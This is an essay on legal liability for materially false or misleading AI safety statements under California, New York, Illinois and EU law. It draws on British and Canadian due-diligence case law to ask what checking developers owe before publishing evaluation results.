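# What Reasonable Precautions Against Misleading Safety Reporting Should Mean for AI Developers

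## Which inaccurate safety statements are unlawful, and which are excused?

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the dangers of those models. A frontier AI framework is a standing policy that sets out which abilities would enable a model to contribute to a catastrophe, how the company looks for those abilities, and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies also publish safety reports, usually when they release a model. The best-known form is the system card, or model card, which describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks remain.

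Most of the evidence in a safety report comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate biological risk, for example, testers might compare two groups of novices planning a laboratory procedure, one using the model and the other using only a search engine. The company then publishes a conclusion based on the results. A typical one would read: *In our tests, the model gave novices no meaningful help towards making a biological weapon beyond what they could already find online.* This is a safety statement, a claim a developer makes to the public, a regulator or investors about its models' dangers or how it manages them.

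The sentence could be wrong because, for example, the testers used an earlier version of the model than the one released, or a software fault cut the model off from its tools halfway through testing. It could also be true but misleading, if the novices had only half an hour with the model. Outsiders can rarely tell, because the developer holds the test records. The expert group on AI that California's governor convened in 2024 compared this situation to that of the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

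### California's two prohibitions

General laws on consumer deception and securities fraud already cover many corporate claims. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, added a rule written for AI developers that took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can therefore adopt a fairly modest framework and comply as long as it follows the framework and describes its own conduct truthfully, so much of the law's force depends on the requirement to be truthful.

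Section 22757.12(e), reproduced in the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits two kinds of statement. A frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its frontier AI framework. Neither prohibition applies if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

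"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
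- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the sample sentence about biological weapons but not a false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, however serious the harm. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer that ends the sample sentence with "beyond what they could already find online" is in effect claiming that the exclusion applies.

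The prohibitions extend beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, so they cover claims in interviews and blog posts as well as in system cards. SB 53 does not define "materially", but in other areas of law the word usually limits liability to points that would matter to a reasonable reader. By that standard, misreporting the result of a bioweapons test would almost certainly be material, though giving the wrong date for a test seldom would be.

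A violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law but owes nothing under the penalty section. Some private plaintiffs may be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that another statute makes unlawful. SB 53 neither authorises nor expressly bars such suits, and no court is known to have ruled on the point.

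The exception for honest and reasonable statements came late in the drafting. The committee's analysts list it among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected that a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" risked punishing developers who had acted in good faith. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty, but the enacted law contains no such grace period. This history suggests that legislators wanted to protect honest mistakes. It gives much less support to a developer whose mistake was honest but careless, because legislators required statements to be reasonable as well as made in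 good faith.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended section 1421(4), in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's two prohibitions and its exception almost word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General enforces the law, and private parties have no right to sue under it. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that the original ceilings were $10 million and $30 million.

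The amendments to the RAISE Act lowered fines but widened liability for misleading statements. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the original bill barred developers only from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, and only in or about their safety protocols and incident disclosures. The amended version drops "knowingly" and covers statements made anywhere. A developer can therefore be liable for a careless misstatement, which was unlikely under the original wording.

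Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 10(f) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same prohibitions and the same two-part exception, and the penalties match New York's. Illinois also requires companies to undergo yearly outside audits and publish a framework from 2028, but its ban on misdescribing compliance with a framework has no such delay. A company that already publishes a framework for California could therefore violate that ban in 2027.

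The exception in all three statutes requires both good faith and reasonableness, joined by "and". Some legal summaries mention only good faith, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and a comparison of the three states' laws by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer relying on these summaries would think honesty was enough.

Another firm, Akerman, likens the Illinois approach to federal securities law because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad. Akerman acknowledges that the comparison is loose, but it explains why these statutes put so much weight on accuracy, since the public has little besides the disclosures to judge by.

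Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider *intentionally or negligently* breached its duties under the Act, failed to comply with a request for documents or information, answered such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignored measures the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. This power took effect on August 2, 2026. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than the American penalties.

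Article 101 does not, however, contain a general ban on misleading the public. If a provider puts the sample sentence about biological weapons on its website, the Commission can fine the provider only if publishing the sentence breaches another duty in the Act. Article 101 applies directly if the provider sends the same sentence in reply to a formal request for information and the sentence is misleading.

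### Dates and federal pre-emption

As of early December 2026, only California's prohibitions are in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Federal law could still override, or pre-empt, all three. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have so far produced only an executive order and draft bills. President Trump's order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* names the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. The order does not by itself displace a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI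 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies. Neither draft has become law, so the state laws still bind developers until Congress or the courts act, as Cooley advised in the spring. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could lead to a federal standard. If Congress did replace the state rules with a duty of care, courts would still have to decide what level of care it requires.

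### Models below the compute threshold

A more immediate limit on the state laws is their compute threshold. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

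Those projections may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. By contrast, analysts for the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the committee that progress came mostly from scaling, or spending more resources on training, though they added that more efficient training might one day lower the compute needed for a dangerous model.

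Anthropic may well still be a frontier developer even if a particular Claude model falls below the threshold, because "most" implies that at least some of its models exceeded it, and one is enough. But the ban on misstating catastrophic risk covers risk from the developer's *frontier models*, and the definition of catastrophic risk also refers to a frontier model. Read literally, neither half of the ban prohibits a false claim that a sub-threshold model cannot help with a biological weapon, even if the model is among the most capable in the world.

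SB 53's history and text both support the literal reading. The committee's analysts list the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the late amendments, so legislators knew they were leaving those models out. SB 53's whistleblower protections also have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to any *foundation* model, a term with no compute threshold. An employee may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model even if the company can make false statements about that model without breaching this ban.

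The gap is narrower than it first appears. A company-wide claim, such as "the risk of catastrophe from our models is low", still covers any model above the threshold. If a company's framework applies to all its models, a false claim to have followed it for a smaller one is arguably a false statement about compliance with the framework. A court might also rely on SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally in light of its purposes, although that can hardly stretch a plain numerical definition very far. A model's status also depends on how its training is counted, and a company that leaves out some of the later training that the statute includes could wrongly place a model below the threshold.

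California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it cannot change the definition itself. Europe's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also consider other criteria. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is thus above the European threshold but below the American one.

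### Levels of fault

Suppose a covered statement turns out to be false, as the sample sentence would be if the model gave novices a great deal of help. Whether the company is liable depends on the level of fault the law requires. Lawyers usually distinguish four levels.

Under *strict liability*, a company is liable for a false statement even if nobody could have discovered the error. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, for example if the model's search tool crashed during the test and nobody read the logs that recorded the crash. *Recklessness* is worse, and would include a manager understanding a tester's warning that the results looked wrong but publishing them without checking. A company acts with *intent* if it knows that the model helped the novices and publishes the opposite.

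| The company's position | Pure strict liability | California, New York and Illinois | EU Article 101 | Original RAISE bill ("knowingly") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the statement was false | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Saw a serious risk of error and published anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable | Doubtful |
| Should have found the error | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Could not reasonably have found the error | Liable | Excused | Not liable | Not liable |

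The table applies only to the kinds of statements that the law in question covers. For the three states, it is also limited to large frontier developers, the only kind that faces a penalty.

The state prohibitions contain no word such as "knowingly", so on their own they would impose strict liability. The exception brings the standard back to something close to negligence by excusing statements that were both honest and reasonable. A developer is therefore liable for a materially false or misleading statement if either condition fails. Usually the doubtful condition will be reasonableness, but honesty can fail instead. If an executive privately distrusts test results that look sound, signs the report anyway, and the distrust turns out to be justified, the statement may have been reasonable on the evidence but was not honest.

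### What the company knew and what it should have found out

Good faith depends on whether the people who made a statement believed it. A court would examine what they knew at the time, including the results they had seen, their drafts and their messages. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, the court would ask what a careful developer in the same position would have found out before publishing. In the case of the unread logs, everyone at the company sincerely believed the sentence about biological weapons, so the company acted in good faith. It probably did not act reasonably, because a few minutes with the logs would have exposed the fault.

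None of the three state laws defines "good faith" or "reasonable," and the two could overlap. California's Commercial Code defines good faith in commercial dealings as both honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, so its definition includes an objective element. If courts applied that definition to SB 53, the word "reasonable" there would add little. Courts generally avoid readings that make a legislature's words redundant, so good faith here seems more likely to mean honesty alone.

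Developers have a better argument about the word "reasonable", which grammatically describes the statement and not the investigation behind it. A company could say that its statement was reasonable because it fairly reflected the evidence in hand, and that the exception did not require it to look for more. But a sentence beginning "in our tests" suggests to readers that the tests could have found the danger, and it is hard to call that sentence reasonable if the company had no good grounds for the suggestion. The legislative findings in SB 53 also weigh against the developers' argument. They refer to "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" in developing advanced AI, and to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York adopted nearly identical findings; Illinois adopted none. The findings are not operative rules, and they concern how companies develop models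 more than what they publish. Still, a court that used them would expect more checking behind a claim about biological weapons than behind a minor claim about a company's internal procedures.

The phrase "under the circumstances" also ties the test to the time of the statement. If researchers invent a better way in June to draw out a model's abilities, that does not make a report from March unreasonable. But a developer that repeats the March claim in July makes a new statement, and the test then applies to the circumstances in July. None of the three laws settles whether a company "makes" a statement again by merely leaving it on its website.

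### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Attorney General would presumably have to prove that the developer made a materially false or misleading statement. None of the three states has settled whether the developer must prove good faith and reasonableness or the Attorney General must prove their absence.

California's Evidence Code generally requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. The exception is in a separate paragraph after the prohibitions and exempts certain statements from them, so it looks like a defence that the developer would have to prove. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) about the federal age-discrimination statute, which exempts employers who act on "reasonable factors other than age". The Court held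 that employers must prove this exemption because Congress had placed it apart from the prohibitions. The decision does not bind a state court interpreting a state AI law.

An Attorney General cannot count on that result. The committee's analysts summarised the California exception as clarifying that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one that was honest and reasonable. If that is right, bad faith or unreasonableness is part of the violation, and the state must prove it. Developers can also point to SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which do assign a burden of proof. Once a whistleblower shows that a protected report contributed to retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Legislators could have written a similar rule for misleading statements. But they may equally have left the matter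 to the ordinary rule in the Evidence Code, which favours the state.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also makes practical sense, because they hold the test logs, the drafts and the record of who objected. Article 101 is clearer, because it requires the Commission to find intention or negligence before imposing a fine. An American developer has no such assurance, and if it kept no record of why it believed a statement, it could lose a close case because it had nothing to show the court.

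## What must a company prove to show that it took all reasonable precautions?

Many British consumer laws punish a false statement even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone, but excuse a company that proves it took enough care. Lawyers call this a due-diligence defence. British courts have applied it for decades to mispriced groceries, knives sold to children and toys with lead paint. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, New York or Illinois, but they show which precautions judges have accepted as sufficient and which they have rejected.

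### The two requirements

The best-known version of this defence is in section 24 of the UK's *Trade Descriptions Act 1968*. A trader committed an offence under the Act if, for example, it advertised a lower price than it charged. To use the defence, the trader first had to show that the offence was due to a mistake, to information someone else had supplied, to the "act or default of another person", or to an accident or some other cause beyond its control. It then had to prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to prevent such an offence by itself or anyone under its control.

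A company needs both precautions and diligence to have a defence. Precautions are the system it sets up, such as instructions, training and checks. Diligence is the work of making sure people follow that system. For the search tool that crashed unnoticed during a test, a precaution would be a rule that someone must read the logs before the company publishes its results, and diligence would be finding out whether anyone does.

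A trader that blamed someone else had to identify that person to the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing, and the prosecutor could then charge that person as well. The Act also contained a narrower defence for traders who supplied goods with a false description on them, if they could prove that they did not know the goods did not match the description and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. This defence is closer to the exception in the American AI statutes, because it depends on what the trader could have discovered. But in practice, a company without a decent system will struggle to show that it could not have found its error.

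### Tesco v Nattrass

The leading decision on section 24 is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 Tesco was selling Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d., a shilling less than usual. The offer was printed on the cheap packets and advertised on a poster in the window of Tesco's Northwich shop. On the evening of September 25 an assistant, Miss Rogers, saw that the marked packets had run out and filled the shelf with full-price ones. She did not tell the manager, Mr Clement, who thought four empty cases were still full of the cheap packets. The next morning a pensioner, Thomas Coane, could find only full-price packets, so he paid 3s. 11d. and complained to an inspector.

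Clement's job included checking the special offers and recording the result in a book. That morning he had written "All special offers O.K." without checking the washing powder. The entries for earlier days that week went into the book only after Coane complained.

The magistrates nevertheless found that Tesco had a sound system. Clement had attended a six-day management course and a half-day course on the Act, and he had a manual with detailed instructions on complying with it. A branch inspector responsible for six to eight shops visited every week. An area controller with about 24 shops ranked above the inspector, then a regional director, then the board.

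The magistrates still convicted Tesco and fined it £25. They thought Clement represented the company when he supervised his staff, so Tesco could not blame him as "another person". On appeal, the Divisional Court disagreed with that reasoning but upheld the conviction. It reasoned that Tesco had delegated its duty of care for the Northwich shop to Clement, so his carelessness was Tesco's own.

All five judges in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, sided with Tesco on both points. They held that "another person" could be anyone except the people who direct the company, such as its directors and company secretary. Clement ran one shop among several hundred and took orders from several layers of supervisors, so Tesco could blame him. (Later law on whose knowledge counts as a company's has moved on from this approach.)

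The judges also held that the duty to take precautions and exercise diligence fell on the people who directed Tesco, who had never delegated it to the shop managers. They had to create an effective system and see that it worked. If they did, a supervisor's lapse within the system did not defeat the defence. Lord Morris described Clement as a cog in a machine that others had devised. Tesco won because the magistrates had already found that its system was sound and that the company had implemented it as far as was reasonably practicable.

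The conditions the judges attached are more useful today than the result. Lord Reid wrote that magistrates would be failing in their duty if they accepted "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". Viscount Dilhorne thought that an employer has not exercised all due diligence if it appoints a competent person and then does nothing to check whether the work gets done. Lord Diplock said that a company that cannot identify whose fault caused the offence shows that its system is defective. He also said that the precautions a court can reasonably expect depend on the gravity of the harm and the nature of the business, including the cost of the precautions.

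However, the decision is poor evidence of how much care is enough, because that was a question of fact and the Lords took the magistrates' answer as given. Other magistrates might have asked how often the inspectors compared the check book with the shelves.

### Blaming the manager

Within six weeks of the decision, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected the Act to let a large company escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). Nicholas Ridley, the minister, replied that blaming a manager was never enough, because the company also had to prove its own precautions and diligence. He suggested that prosecutors should charge the guilty person and "not anyone handy". Another MP, J. T. Price, worried that if prosecutors always pursued the person closest to the offence, the main culprits might escape.

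Ridley described the law correctly, and the House of Lords had already answered a version of the complaint. The prosecution had argued that this would create one law for the rich and another for the poor, since a shopkeeper who ran a single store would have no manager to blame. Lord Reid answered that the shopkeeper's counterpart was Clement, whom the authorities could have prosecuted.

That answer would not work under the American AI statutes. Their penalties apply to large frontier developers, and an evaluator who works for one is not a developer. If a company could escape by blaming a careless evaluator, the state could not fine anyone. The Lords also reasoned from the principles of criminal law, but the AI penalties are civil, and Lord Morris noted that civil courts regularly hold employers responsible for their employees' wrongdoing. An American court therefore has good reasons to reject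 the holding on "another person", even if it accepts the Lords' account of what a careful company does.

### Canada's general rule

In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada made a similar defence available even where a statute does not mention one. The city of Sault Ste Marie had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the contractor's dump polluted a creek and a river. Ontario prosecuted the city as well as the contractor. Until then, courts dealing with such offences mostly had to choose between requiring the prosecution to prove a guilty mind, which was often impossible, and finding the defendant guilty however careful it had been.

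Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the court, placed most offences that protect public welfare in a middle category. The prosecution has to prove only that the forbidden event took place. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, either that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the event or that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent. For an employer, this means proving that it had a proper system and took reasonable steps to make it work. Dickson doubted that punishing careful people would raise standards, since they are already doing what they can. He also thought it fair to give defendants the burden of proof, because they usually know best what they did to prevent the harm. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial to decide whether the city itself had taken reasonable care.

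The three American statutes reach much the same middle position through their express exception, although it is unsettled who bears the burden of proof under it. Dickson's alternative, a reasonable but mistaken belief, also suits safety statements well, because a developer that wrongly tells the public its model cannot help with a weapon has usually believed something factually false.

### Relying on suppliers without testing

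Companies often cite someone else's promise as proof that they took care. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*, a guide for traders, describes how this argument failed in *Garrett v Boots* (1980). Prosecutors charged Boots, a large chain of chemists, over pencils that contained too much heavy metal. Boots had told its suppliers about the safety regulations and made compliance a condition of its contracts. The Divisional Court held that this might be enough for a village shop but not for Boots, which could have tested some pencils at random. The court accepted that random tests might have missed the metal, but held that testing was still a reasonable precaution that Boots should have taken.

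A developer that skipped an obvious check would face the same difficulty. It could not establish the defence by arguing that the check might have found nothing.

Whether a company took all reasonable precautions depends heavily on the cost of the check it didn't make. A jeweller sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water after an hour in a bowl, and defended itself by citing the wholesaler's reputation. It lost because it could have tested a watch in a glass of water. The crisp maker Golden Wonder sold some underweight bags but won, because it used the best filling machines available, checked the output at random, and could not afford to weigh each of 20 million bags a week.

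Courts have also rejected tests that were little more than a gesture. Raysun, a large importer, asked its agents to pass on only *adverse* test reports about its crayons. None arrived. The court observed that this silence did not show that anyone had tested the crayons at all. Raysun had also tested a single packet itself, from a yearly consignment of at least 84,000. In another case an importer of toys with detachable eyes had tested 18 out of 80,000, and the court required the company to prove that its sampling was statistically adequate. (How many trials an AI evaluation needs is a separate question, taken up later.)

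An AI company could easily repeat Raysun's mistake. If executives tell their evaluation team to report only when a model crosses a danger threshold, they will hear nothing whether the model is safe, the test breaks down, or the test never takes place. Executives can avoid this by requiring a report of every completed test, including those in which the model stays below the threshold.

Oxfordshire County Council also describes a toy wholesaler whose toys had lead paint. The wholesaler had given trading standards officers an open invitation to visit and take samples, but the court held that it could not pass its responsibility to the regulator. A developer that gives a government institute access to its model should expect the same ruling if it has not done its own testing.

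### Croydon v Pinch a Pound

Pinch a Pound, a corner shop in Croydon, south London, did have a system for preventing sales to children. On November 8, 2008, two 15-year-old boys working with trading standards officers took a utility knife from an open display there and bought it without anyone asking their age. Selling a knife to a child was an offence, but the law allowed a defence in the same words as section 24. In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), the High Court examined the shop's signs, its training and its "refusals book", in which staff recorded sales they had turned down.

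The signs, the training and the refusals book all had serious faults. The signs were handwritten and vague, and told staff to sell nothing "offensive" to anyone under 18. The owners trained staff by word of mouth and kept no training records. The owners themselves had learned the law mainly from newspapers and other shops, and one of them, Roger Dunning, classed knives with retractable blades as tools. An assistant estimated that she refused a sale about once a day, which should have produced some 20 entries in the refusals book, but she had made only one. Dunning looked at the book every evening and noticed that staff were filling it in incorrectly. He asked them for better descriptions of customers and otherwise relied on their common sense.

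The Crown Court criticised each part of this system but was "just persuaded" to acquit, noting that the shop had an unblemished record after about 35 years of trading. On appeal, the High Court directed it to convict. Mr Justice Roderick Evans explained that precautions and diligence are both required. A company must set up reasonable measures, then make sure that staff follow them and that the measures remain adequate for the risk. No reasonable court that had identified such serious shortcomings could find that Pinch a Pound had proved this.

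The lower court had also apparently asked whether Pinch a Pound was negligent and had a "reprehensible" state of mind, a phrase it took from Lord Diplock in *Tesco*. The High Court rejected that test because it risked requiring proof of positive fault. The company's failure to prove due diligence was enough, even if its intentions were good.

Dunning's own definition of a knife did not help either. Lord Justice Pill remarked that the statute's classification was the one that counted. A developer's definitions could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer decides that help with acquiring a pathogen falls outside its "biological weapons" tests, then tells the public that its model gives no meaningful help towards making such a weapon. A court would judge the published claim, and the developer's internal categories would be little defence.

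Roderick Evans also wrote in the judgment that the law requires all *reasonable* precautions, not every possible one. A company does not lose the defence merely because it adds a new precaution after the offence. Pinch a Pound later adopted a policy of asking for proof of age from anyone who looked under 21, and the judge did not hold this against it.

### R v Skansen Interiors

In 2018, a jury considered a similar argument about Skansen Interiors, a London office-refurbishment firm with about 30 staff. Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 took "adequate" to be no stricter than reasonable in all the circumstances.

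*The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Skansen's defence lawyers Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, gives the fullest account of the case. Skansen's managing director paid £10,000 to a project manager at another company to win two contracts worth £6 million in total, and promised him another £29,000. False invoices disguised the payments as fees for surveys and drawings. When someone questioned how the company had allocated these costs, the managers involved told the accounts team to move them to an unrelated overseas expenses code. A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious, introduced an anti-bribery policy and began an investigation. The company stopped the £29,000 payment, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police.

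Skansen argued that a firm working from one open-plan room did not need elaborate controls. It pointed out that its general policies, one of which hung on the office walls, already called for honesty, that its invoices needed several approvals, and that it had caught the largest payment. The prosecution replied that Skansen had never checked whether staff read the policies, had few records of efforts to promote compliance, had made nobody responsible for preventing bribery, and had done nothing when the Bribery Act came into force. It added that Skansen had not trained staff to spot red flags, which are facts that would make a careful person doubt what they had been told and ask questions.

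The jury convicted Skansen. The company was dormant and had no assets by then, so the judge imposed no punishment. Hogan Lovells' *Delusions of adequacy* (2018) quotes her as saying that a company with funds would have faced "a substantial financial penalty".

Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell which of Skansen's failings decided the case. Qureshi and colleagues infer that even small companies may need documented procedures aimed specifically at bribery. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a single verdict in a case where the managing director himself arranged the bribes. The invoices are perhaps more instructive for AI developers, because someone raised a problem and got an answer from the people who had caused it. An evaluator who doubts a result needs to be able to raise it with someone who did not produce the result and is not responsible for the launch date.

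According to Hogan Lovells, prosecutors also argued that the new 2014 policy showed that the earlier ones had been inadequate. That argument is in tension with the judge's view in the Croydon case that a later precaution does not by itself defeat the defence. A company that improves its controls after an error should still expect a prosecutor to use the improvement against it, though a judge might accept the argument only in part.

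### The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud

The Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024) describes a similar British offence for fraud, in force since September 1, 2025 under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation commits the offence if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. Prosecutors need not show that any director or senior manager ordered the fraud or knew about it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

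Under the official guidance, the Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. It can be based anywhere, but the fraud must be connected to the UK, for example because part of it took place there or the victim lost money there.

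The offence could therefore cover a safety statement by an American developer, but only if someone was dishonest. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intend by making it to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. For example, a team leader might know that the company's model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but assure a British bank that tests found no meaningful help, in order to win a contract. If a court found this dishonest, then even if the directors had believed the assurance was true, the developer would be liable unless it proved that its procedures were reasonable.

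If everyone involved had honestly misread the results, there would be no fraud and so no British offence, however careless they had been. The American AI statutes can cover that kind of carelessness. A dishonest claim in a blog post would be harder to prosecute under the British offence, because prosecutors would need to link it to an intended gain, such as sales or investment.

Two of the Home Office's examples resemble false evaluation results. In one, a laboratory manager falsifies efficiency tests so that a British manufacturer's heating appliances qualify for government grants. In the other, the head of a technical department falsifies pollution data for a regulator so that the company avoids penalties. According to the guidance, people who provide services *to* an organisation, such as outside engineers, are generally not associated with it. On that view, a developer would not usually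 be liable for fraud by an independent testing company, though the testing company itself might be if it was large enough.

The Home Office groups reasonable procedures under six principles:

- commitment from senior management;
- an assessment of the risk of fraud;
- procedures in proportion to that risk;
- checks on the people who act for the organisation;
- communication and training;
- monitoring and review.

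The Home Office says it will rarely be reasonable to have carried out no risk assessment. The assessment should consider what might tempt people to cheat, including bonuses, deadlines and an upcoming stock market flotation. If managers decide to take no measures against a particular risk, they should record the decision with the name and position of whoever authorised it. The Home Office also recommends that the fraud-prevention plan be tested by people who did not write it.

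Organisations typically review these assessments every two years. That would be far too slow for a developer that releases several models a year, and the guidance allows for earlier reviews when circumstances change. Neither following the guidance nor complying with other regulations guarantees a defence, so a developer could not show that its procedures against fraud were reasonable just by pointing to the framework it published for California.

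### From shop goods to AI evaluations

A careful developer would first identify the ways a particular statement could be wrong, then take a precaution against each, such as comparing the tested and released versions of the model. According to Business Companion, a guidance website for British traders, the British defence fails if the company left out any reasonable precaution. The American exception does not contain the word "all", so a company that missed one check could still rely on it if the remaining evidence made the statement reasonable.

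A large developer has less excuse for skimping on checks because of its size and the danger involved. Boots had to do more than a village shop, and the judges in the Croydon case took account of public concern about knife crime. Much more would be expected of a large frontier developer that makes a claim about mass deaths than was expected in either case. Cost is still relevant, as it was in the Golden Wonder crisps case, and a developer need not repeat a months-long study for every minor update, but it could hardly use cost to excuse leaving test logs unread.

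The developer would also need evidence that its system worked on the day. A form is weak evidence if staff can complete it without looking, or several days late, as Clement's book shows. Software can automatically record which version of a model testers used, when each test ran and who approved the result. The missing entries in Pinch a Pound's refusals book suggested that staff were not following the system. Similarly, a company whose reviewers have raised no objections in a year of releases should question whether they are actually reviewing them.

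Once a company learns of a failure, it has to respond. Dunning knew that staff were misusing the refusals book and did little more than ask them to improve. If users show after launch that a model can do something the evaluation missed, a developer that repeats its original claim without investigating is in a worse position than Dunning was.

These comparisons are weaker when the question is whether the test itself was good enough. A laboratory can check a pencil against a legal limit on metal, but no law defines how much help to a novice is "meaningful", and experts disagree about how to measure it. Random sampling worked for pencils because they might differ from one another. Copies of the same model are identical, so the uncertainty is about what instructions and tools people will use and how persistent they will be. Testers who find no dangerous ability have therefore learned less than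 a chemist who finds no lead in a pencil, even if they followed every step of their procedure.

Where the right test is uncertain, courts may look to accepted practice. Oxfordshire County Council describes a garage whose salesman gave a car a false mileage reading. The garage succeeded with the defence because it had trained its sales staff in a recognised code of practice drawn up in consultation with the Office of Fair Trading. But the council also describes a toymaker that lost even though a test report showed that its tricycle met the relevant published standard, because the tricycle did not meet the legal safety requirements. The American AI statutes let each developer write its own framework, so complying with that framework is weaker evidence of care than complying with a code that a regulator helped to write.

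Developers can change the claim, a precaution that a seller of contaminated pencils lacks. The magistrates in *Tesco* found that if Clement had known about the empty shelf, he would have cut the poster in half or sold the ordinary packets at the lower price. A developer whose novices had only half an hour with the model may not be able to run a longer study before launch, but it can publish the time limit beside the result and leave out any broader conclusion.

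## What investigation does securities law expect before a statement is published?

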